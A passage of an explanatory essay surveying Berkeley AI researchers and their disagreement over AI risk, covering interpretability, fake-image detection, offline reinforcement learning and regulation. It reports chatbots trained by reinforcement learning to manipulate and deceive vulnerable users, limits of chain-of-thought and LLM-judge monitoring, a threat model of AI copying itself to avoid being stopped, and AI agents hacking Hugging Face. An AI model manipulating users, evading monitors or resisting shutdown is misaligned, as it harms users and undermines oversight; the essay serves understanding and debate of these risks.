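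Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had taken over the company's daily operations in August 2026 and would oversee the development of Gemini. If Dragan still runs Gemini safety, her teams presumably now report to him. By September, the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform started by Google researchers, had published a piece by Shah and Dragan, so she was probably still with the company that autumn. Her exact position is less certain because the piece gives no job title for her.

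The essay argues that people should remain able to read an AI system's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and check it for scheming and deception. The chatbot experiment offers some support. When Williams and colleagues let a manipulative chatbot write private notes, the notes often showed a willingness to deceive that its messages to the user did not.

But the notes also nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). It arose even though they had trained the chatbot only on its answers, not on its notes. A monitor that accepts a model's stated reasons at face value could therefore miss a lot, even if the model writes them in plain English.

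### Steinhardt's path to interpretability

Both Dragan papers above draw on Steinhardt's work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the term "negative side effect", their name for failures like the lava one, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Steinhardt wrote with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three others. Williams and colleagues cited a 2023 work by Steinhardt for the argument that a system has an incentive to influence the source of its reward.

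He did his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and later worked at OpenAI. In its profile of him, the AI safety nonprofit LawZero calls *Concrete Problems* the field's "foundational research roadmap" and credits him with designing MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from school mathematics to law. MMLU measures knowledge, not safety, so a model could do very well on it and still behave like the chatbot that picked out vulnerable users.

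Steinhardt has also worked on forecasting AI progress. The *Community Perspective* from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds him, calls this work influential and says that academic and policy publications have cited it. Benchmarks and forecasts help people decide how urgently to prepare, but they don't explain why a model behaves as it does.

That question belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to *Fellows Community*, the project that Schmidt Sciences funds aims to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. It uses AI mostly because a large model has far more internal parts, and produces far more text, than researchers could examine by hand.

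Some of his recent papers study the internal workings of models directly. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Steinhardt, Jacob*, includes *LatentQA* (2026), which is about teaching language models to translate activations, the numbers a model computes while it works, into ordinary language. In principle, someone could then ask what a model is representing at a given moment instead of relying on what it writes. This would be especially useful when a model's chain of thought is misleading, although the translation could also be wrong.

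Other papers study behavior from outside the model. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) is about using AI agents to bring out particular behaviors in a language model. Steinhardt also wrote *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) with Dragan and Erik Jones. If safe models can be dangerous in combination, a developer can't establish safety by testing its own model in isolation.

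There is serious doubt about how much researchers can learn by studying a model's internals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and would instead work on specific safety problems and measure whether its methods helped. They were describing their own team's change of strategy, not criticizing Steinhardt, but the concern applies to anyone who hopes to understand a model by reverse-engineering it.

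A 2026 paper in another publication list, dblp's *Jacob Steinhardt*, points the other way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu, Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann argue that circuits, the groups of internal parts that produce a behavior, involve relatively few neurons. If this holds widely, researchers may be able to study neurons directly instead of first regrouping them into more meaningful units, which would make reverse-engineering easier. Someone would still have to show that reverse-engineering prevents harm. Steinhardt's work on behavior doesn't depend on the answer.

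### Transluce and Steinhardt's position at Berkeley

Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and is its chief executive. LawZero describes Transluce's purpose as building public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems, and steering AI development for the public good. In his profile for MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, Steinhardt emphasizes that the technology should be open and scalable. A separate nonprofit makes sense for this work because academic groups are rarely set up to maintain software for others, and AI companies have a stake in the results of evaluations of their own models.

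One method he favors is to have a language model search large numbers of another system's conversations for patterns that "perhaps shouldn't be there", as he told Schmidt Sciences. The chatbot experiment suggests that this method is useful but could miss subtler problems. A language model acting as judge reliably recognized the harmful therapy and political answers, which the public benchmarks had missed, but it was much less reliable on the booking and advice conversations.

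Williams and colleagues noted that a check like theirs requires inputs similar to the ones used in training, which normally only the developer has. An outside lab might never find the kind of user who triggers the bad behavior. Agents that search for such inputs automatically could plausibly help, and probably more than adding more fixed benchmarks would, but they would need to find rare triggers without knowing in advance what to look for.

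Steinhardt has kept his Berkeley post. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (April 2025), a speaker profile for a conference in Singapore, lists him as an associate professor in statistics and in electrical engineering and computer sciences. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* gives the same rank. The MATS profile lists him as part of BAIR but still has his earlier title of assistant professor. LawZero says he runs a research group at Berkeley alongside Transluce. None of these profiles mentions a leave of absence.

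Steinhardt's outside job probably makes him a busier adviser, and Dragan's may make her an absent one if she is on leave. Both were still publishing with Berkeley colleagues in 2025. Besides the paper on combinations of models, they wrote one that year with Dan Klein and others on teaching language models to describe their uncertainty. Steinhardt also published with Russell on monitoring what language models represent internally, with Alexei Efros on the neurons of an image model, and with BAIR's co-director Trevor Darrell on measuring qualitative differences between language models.

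## Malik, Efros, Levine and Jordan, and the faculty's disagreement over AI risk

Alexei Efros, Sergey Levine, Jitendra Malik and Michael I. Jordan are among Berkeley's best-known AI researchers. None of them is mainly a safety researcher, though Efros and Levine have done work that matters for safety. Jordan has argued for years that people who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) are worrying about the wrong thing. Five of his Berkeley colleagues, including Darrell and Abbeel, took nearly the opposite view in a paper they co-wrote.

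### Efros and fake images

Early detectors of AI-generated images, when trained on one generator's images, often did little better than chance on another's. This was a problem because someone checking a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which program made it. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), Efros's group and collaborators at Adobe tested whether a single detector could do better. They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them fakes made by 20 versions of one generator, ProGAN, each trained on a different category of picture. They then tested the classifier on 11 generators, including ProGAN.

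They blurred some of the training images at random and compressed some as JPEG files, as happens to pictures that people share online. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. Chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100.

| Generator | Unaltered training images | Blur and JPEG, each with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (new images) | 100 | 100 |
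| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| SAN (sharpens low-resolution images) | 93.6 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 98.2 | 66.3 |
| Mean of all 11 | 90.1 | 90.8 |

The two means are almost the same, but the individual scores differ widely. Altering the images helped a lot with GauGAN and hurt badly with face swaps, which are probably the fakes that worry people most. Altering them with only 10% probability was a reasonable compromise. The mean rose to 92.6, and the face-swap score was 89.0. Using more varied pictures also raised the mean, from 81.3 with two categories to 91.4 with 16.

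A good ranking score doesn't make a detector usable. Suppose one image in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 90 fakes and 495 real ones, so only about 15% of the images it flags are fake. Average precision on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images doesn't reveal this. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors across different models, datasets and kinds of post-processing, and concluded that they were not yet robust enough for real-world use.

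The 2019 scores are a poor guide to how detectors fared in 2025 or 2026, so the "for now" in the title was sensible. All 11 generators built pictures through repeated convolution and enlargement, and the detector probably learned flaws that this process leaves behind. Most leading generators since the study have used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

### Levine and learning from recorded data

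Reinforcement learning normally requires a system to make mistakes, which is acceptable in a video game but much less acceptable in a hospital or on a road. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training only on previously collected data. In their 2020 tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues saw possible uses in health care, education and robotics, but thought the limits of existing algorithms made them hard to achieve.

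The central difficulty is with actions that the data doesn't cover. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. They repeatedly adjust this estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over every possible next action a′, including actions that nobody ever tried.

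Suppose a hospital's records cover doses of 5 mg and 10 mg, with average results of 4 and 6. A neural network that extends the trend in a straight line will estimate 22 for a dose of 50 mg, though the actual result may be disastrous. A system that could experiment would try the large dose and correct its estimate, though this could harm the patient. An offline system learns only from the existing records, so it never gets that correction. Its training update also copies the 22 into its estimates for earlier decisions that lead to the 50 mg dose.

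So an offline method has to discount actions that its data doesn't cover well. One way is to subtract a penalty that grows as the data gets sparser. With a penalty of 1 for each recorded dose and 30 for 50 mg, the three scores become 3, 5 and −8, and the system picks 10 mg. Another way is to keep the system close to the choices that people made in the data. Inverse reward design, a method Dragan co-developed for robots that encounter unfamiliar terrain, uses similar reasoning, but there the uncertainty is about what people want rather than what an action will lead to.

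But if the doctors in the records mostly chose badly, a system that stays near their choices may not improve on them much. Offline learning makes training safer, but the first real use of the system is still a kind of trial. It also does nothing to correct a badly chosen reward, so it seems to contribute little to alignment.

In 2024 Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose AI models for controlling robots. Reusing recorded experience suits robotics because collecting it is slow and robots' mistakes can cause damage. Neither Levine nor Efros has a well-known position on catastrophic AI risk.

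### Malik at Berkeley and Amazon

Malik came to Berkeley in 1986 and has worked on vision for most of the time since. Infosys Prize's *Prof. Jitendra Malik* lists him as then director of research at Facebook AI Research. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Robot Learning, With Inspiration From Child Development*, the notice for a seminar on February 13, 2026, lists him as both a Berkeley professor and a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon. Abbeel also works at Amazon, so two of the three people known to have directed BAIR have taken senior jobs there.

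The seminar was about what robots still can't do. Malik thought that walking had improved a lot and that the biggest remaining challenge was handling objects with many-fingered hands, for which researchers lack the huge datasets available for language and vision. He proposed an approach that draws on how children learn, in which a robot would watch people, reconstruct their bodies, hands and surroundings in three dimensions, and then practice in a physics simulator.

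Simulation is another way to avoid the safety problem Levine works on, since a robot that drops a knife in a simulator hurts nobody. But the simulator has to model the things that matter accurately. Malik noted that imitating what can be seen isn't enough, because a robot also has to account for the forces when it touches something. His goal of "sufficient reliability in widely varying environments" would reduce accidents but, like Darrell's work on driving, has little to do with alignment.

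Malik doesn't seem to have taken a clear public position on catastrophic AI risk, and his research topics are poor evidence of his views on it.

### Jordan's argument

Jordan's views are much better documented. He helped develop several of the basic statistical methods of machine learning and is now mainly in Paris. In the podcast episode *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem* (November 30, 2026), Schrepel introduced him as a senior researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and a distinguished professor emeritus at Berkeley. BAIR co-presented his talk "How AI Fails Us, and How Economics Can Help" in April 2023, according to CITRIS's *Michael I. Jordan on Economics in AI* (2023).

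Jordan set out the first version of his argument in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. In it, he describes how a geneticist saw white spots on a prenatal ultrasound and told him and his wife that the spots meant a raised risk of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the risk estimate came from a study done with a lower-resolution machine, and suspected that the new machine was showing spots the old one would have missed. No individual step was foolish, but nobody was responsible for checking that the old data still applied to new equipment.

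From cases like this he argued that "human-imitative AI", the project of building a machine that thinks like a person, is only one goal among several. Other goals are to build tools that extend what people can do, and to build networks of data, devices and services that people rely on. Imitating human thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving these. A safe transport system, for example, might look more like air traffic control than a collection of cars that each imitate a human driver. He concluded that society needs a new branch of engineering for such systems, as it once needed civil and chemical engineering.

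Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, gave the argument an economic basis. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Much of human intelligence is social. People become more capable through markets and cultures, and a market can be intelligent in its own right because it makes decisions and spreads risk.
2. A language model is also a collective product. It combines contributions from a vast number of people, so comparing it to a culture is as valid as comparing it to a person.
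3. Much useful knowledge will stay local, because it is fleeting or because its owners have reasons not to share it. One central model will not have all of it.
4. Acting well therefore depends on handling uncertainty. Language models pick up the vocabulary of uncertainty from human writers but don't handle it reliably enough for high-stakes decisions.
5. The people and companies in such a system have their own interests and will withhold or distort information, so designers must think about incentives.
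6. Engineers should therefore design whole systems that combine computing, statistics and economics, with social welfare as an explicit goal from the start.

His best example for safety is a regulator deciding which self-driving vehicles to allow on the road. The companies know more about their vehicles than the regulator does, and they want to make money. Suppose an unsafe vehicle has a 5% chance of passing the tests, approval is worth $1 billion, and testing costs the company $10 million. Submitting an unsafe vehicle then earns $40 million on average ($50 million − $10 million), so companies will do it, and even a regulator with a 5% error rate may approve many unsafe vehicles. If a fee raises the total cost to $60 million, submitting an unsafe vehicle loses $10 million on average, but a company whose vehicle has a 90% chance of passing still expects to gain $840 million.

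Jordan and colleagues have generalized this idea to a menu of contracts. Each contract links the company's payoff to an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the vehicle is unsafe. With the right prices, a company that knows its vehicle is unsafe can't expect to profit from any of the contracts, while a company with a good vehicle can choose the terms that suit it. The approach works only if the company knows roughly how safe its product is and the tests cover the failures that matter. Both conditions may be harder to meet for a general-purpose AI system than for a car.

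The first three premises are plausible, but they don't show that powerful AI agents are harmless. Agents trading with each other could do damage that none would do alone, as Steinhardt, Dragan and Jones found with combinations of safe models. The comparison with a culture also fits less well once developers train a model further by reinforcement learning. The chatbots that Carroll and Dragan studied learned to single out gullible users because manipulating them earned approval.

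Jordan does see dangers in AI, mainly in who controls it. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, criticizes the pursuit of large autonomous systems as "both unproductive and dangerous". It argues that this pursuit tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite.

### The *Science* paper

The opposing view has strong support among BAIR's leaders. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 authors, five of them with Berkeley affiliations: Darrell, Abbeel, Dragan, Russell and Dawn Song. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the group wrote the manuscript.

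Their argument starts from the speed of AI progress. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends increased effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, and thought AI might surpass people in many critical areas within that decade or the next. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

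They then described how people might lose control of AI. Even careful developers may build systems with unwanted goals, because of the gaps in rewards and training data that inverse reward design tries to address. Such a system could gain people's trust, acquire money, exploit software vulnerabilities or copy itself across servers to avoid being stopped. It might not need to do any of this, because people may hand over control voluntarily. If AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions may lose to those that don't. The worst outcome they considered was human extinction.

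The competition argument seems the more robust of the two because it doesn't require an AI system to plan against anyone. It is also an economic argument about incentives, the kind Jordan wants engineers to make.

They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also asked governments to:

- require incident reporting, whistleblower protection and registration of the most advanced systems;
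- give outside auditors full access to those systems from the start of development;
- make developers show in advance that their plans keep risks acceptable, as aircraft makers do;
- hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented;
- be ready to license, restrict or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and would relax if progress slowed. People who doubt the forecasts can accept this plan more easily, since they should expect most of the strict rules never to apply. The plan depends, however, on tests that can detect dangerous capabilities, and the paper acknowledged that existing tests could demonstrate such capabilities but not reliably rule them out.

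Since signing, Abbeel has taken charge of Amazon's frontier model research, so many of these demands would now apply to his own group, though he presumably doesn't decide how Amazon spends a third of its AI budget.

### The dispute over California's bill

Berkeley professors publicly disagreed in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess their safety before training them. In August, Russell signed a statement with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) that called the bill "an important and reasonable first step". According to TIME, they rejected the charge that it would hold back innovation, arguing that it covered only the largest models and that the big developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions.

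On the other side, Berkeley's Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia were the first three names on a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. In *Open Letter*, Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues said they supported evidence-based regulation but feared that this bill would stifle open-source AI. Gonzalez added that open models are essential for research, including safety research. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which lobbied against the bill, publicized a statement by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere who objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". Malik, Efros, Levine and Jordan were not among the 228 names on the veto letter, but that doesn't mean they supported the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

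The *Science* paper called for protecting low-risk academic research from bureaucracy. Gonzalez's objection shows why an exemption for universities might not be enough. Academics often study models that companies have trained and released, so a law that makes companies reluctant to release them would also harm academic research. People who take extreme risks seriously can acknowledge that harm. The disagreement is over whether it is worth accepting, which depends largely on how likely one thinks the extreme risks are.

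### The two positions in 2026

That summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the fall, Cerf (2026) asked Jordan about the hack in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper *Libération*. Jordan mostly blamed bad engineering. He said OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do what they liked, and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. He dismissed as science fiction the idea that the agents were self-aware and wanted to destroy people.

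He is probably right about the engineering. But chemical engineers do set off explosions on purpose, in chambers built to contain them, so the mistake may have been failing to contain the agents more than testing what they would do. The *Science* paper's argument also doesn't depend on machines being self-aware. The paper warned that AI was getting better at hacking and that well-meaning developers might lose control of it. AI systems had limited autonomy when it was written. Less than three years later, agents had broken into an outside company's platform.

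This is evidence for the early steps of their argument, but not yet for the last one. The hack doesn't show that agents can keep control of systems while people try to remove them, let alone that people might lose control permanently. If there were evidence that agents had copied themselves to other servers and resisted removal, it would be much harder to attribute to one badly run experiment.

Jordan also questioned the motives of AI companies, calling their appeals to slow down "theater" and suspecting that talk of saving humanity would give them an excuse when they missed financial targets. This may be partly true of companies preparing to sell shares, but it applies less well to the *Science* paper, most of whose authors worked at universities and asked for powers that companies would find inconvenient. Jordan made an exception for Yoshua Bengio, the paper's first author, who he said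 does work that directly addresses safety. He was harsher on Geoffrey Hinton, who described a route to superintelligence in which a digital brain is copied many times and the copies pool what they learn. Jordan found none of the steps credible. But the paper's case for caution doesn't depend on that route, and rejecting the route doesn't answer the argument about competition.

The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests. Jordan wants AI to become a mature engineering field in which people can diagnose and repair failures, and he wrote that at present "We are winging it". If he is right, that is a good reason to make developers demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it, even if superintelligence never arrives.

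Neither side has moved much since. In 2025, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, again including Russell, backed another California bill, SB 813, and praised its ability to adapt as the technology changes. Dragan's 2026 essay with Shah on keeping AI reasoning readable reflects similar concerns. In May 2026, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* summarized Jordan's view that talk of superintelligence is a harmful distraction for young researchers. In the November podcast with Schrepel, he was still frustrated with a debate between people who want to build ever bigger models and people who fear that machines will kill everyone. He preferred to discuss language models that sound equally certain about everything, and how to pay the people whose knowledge goes into them.
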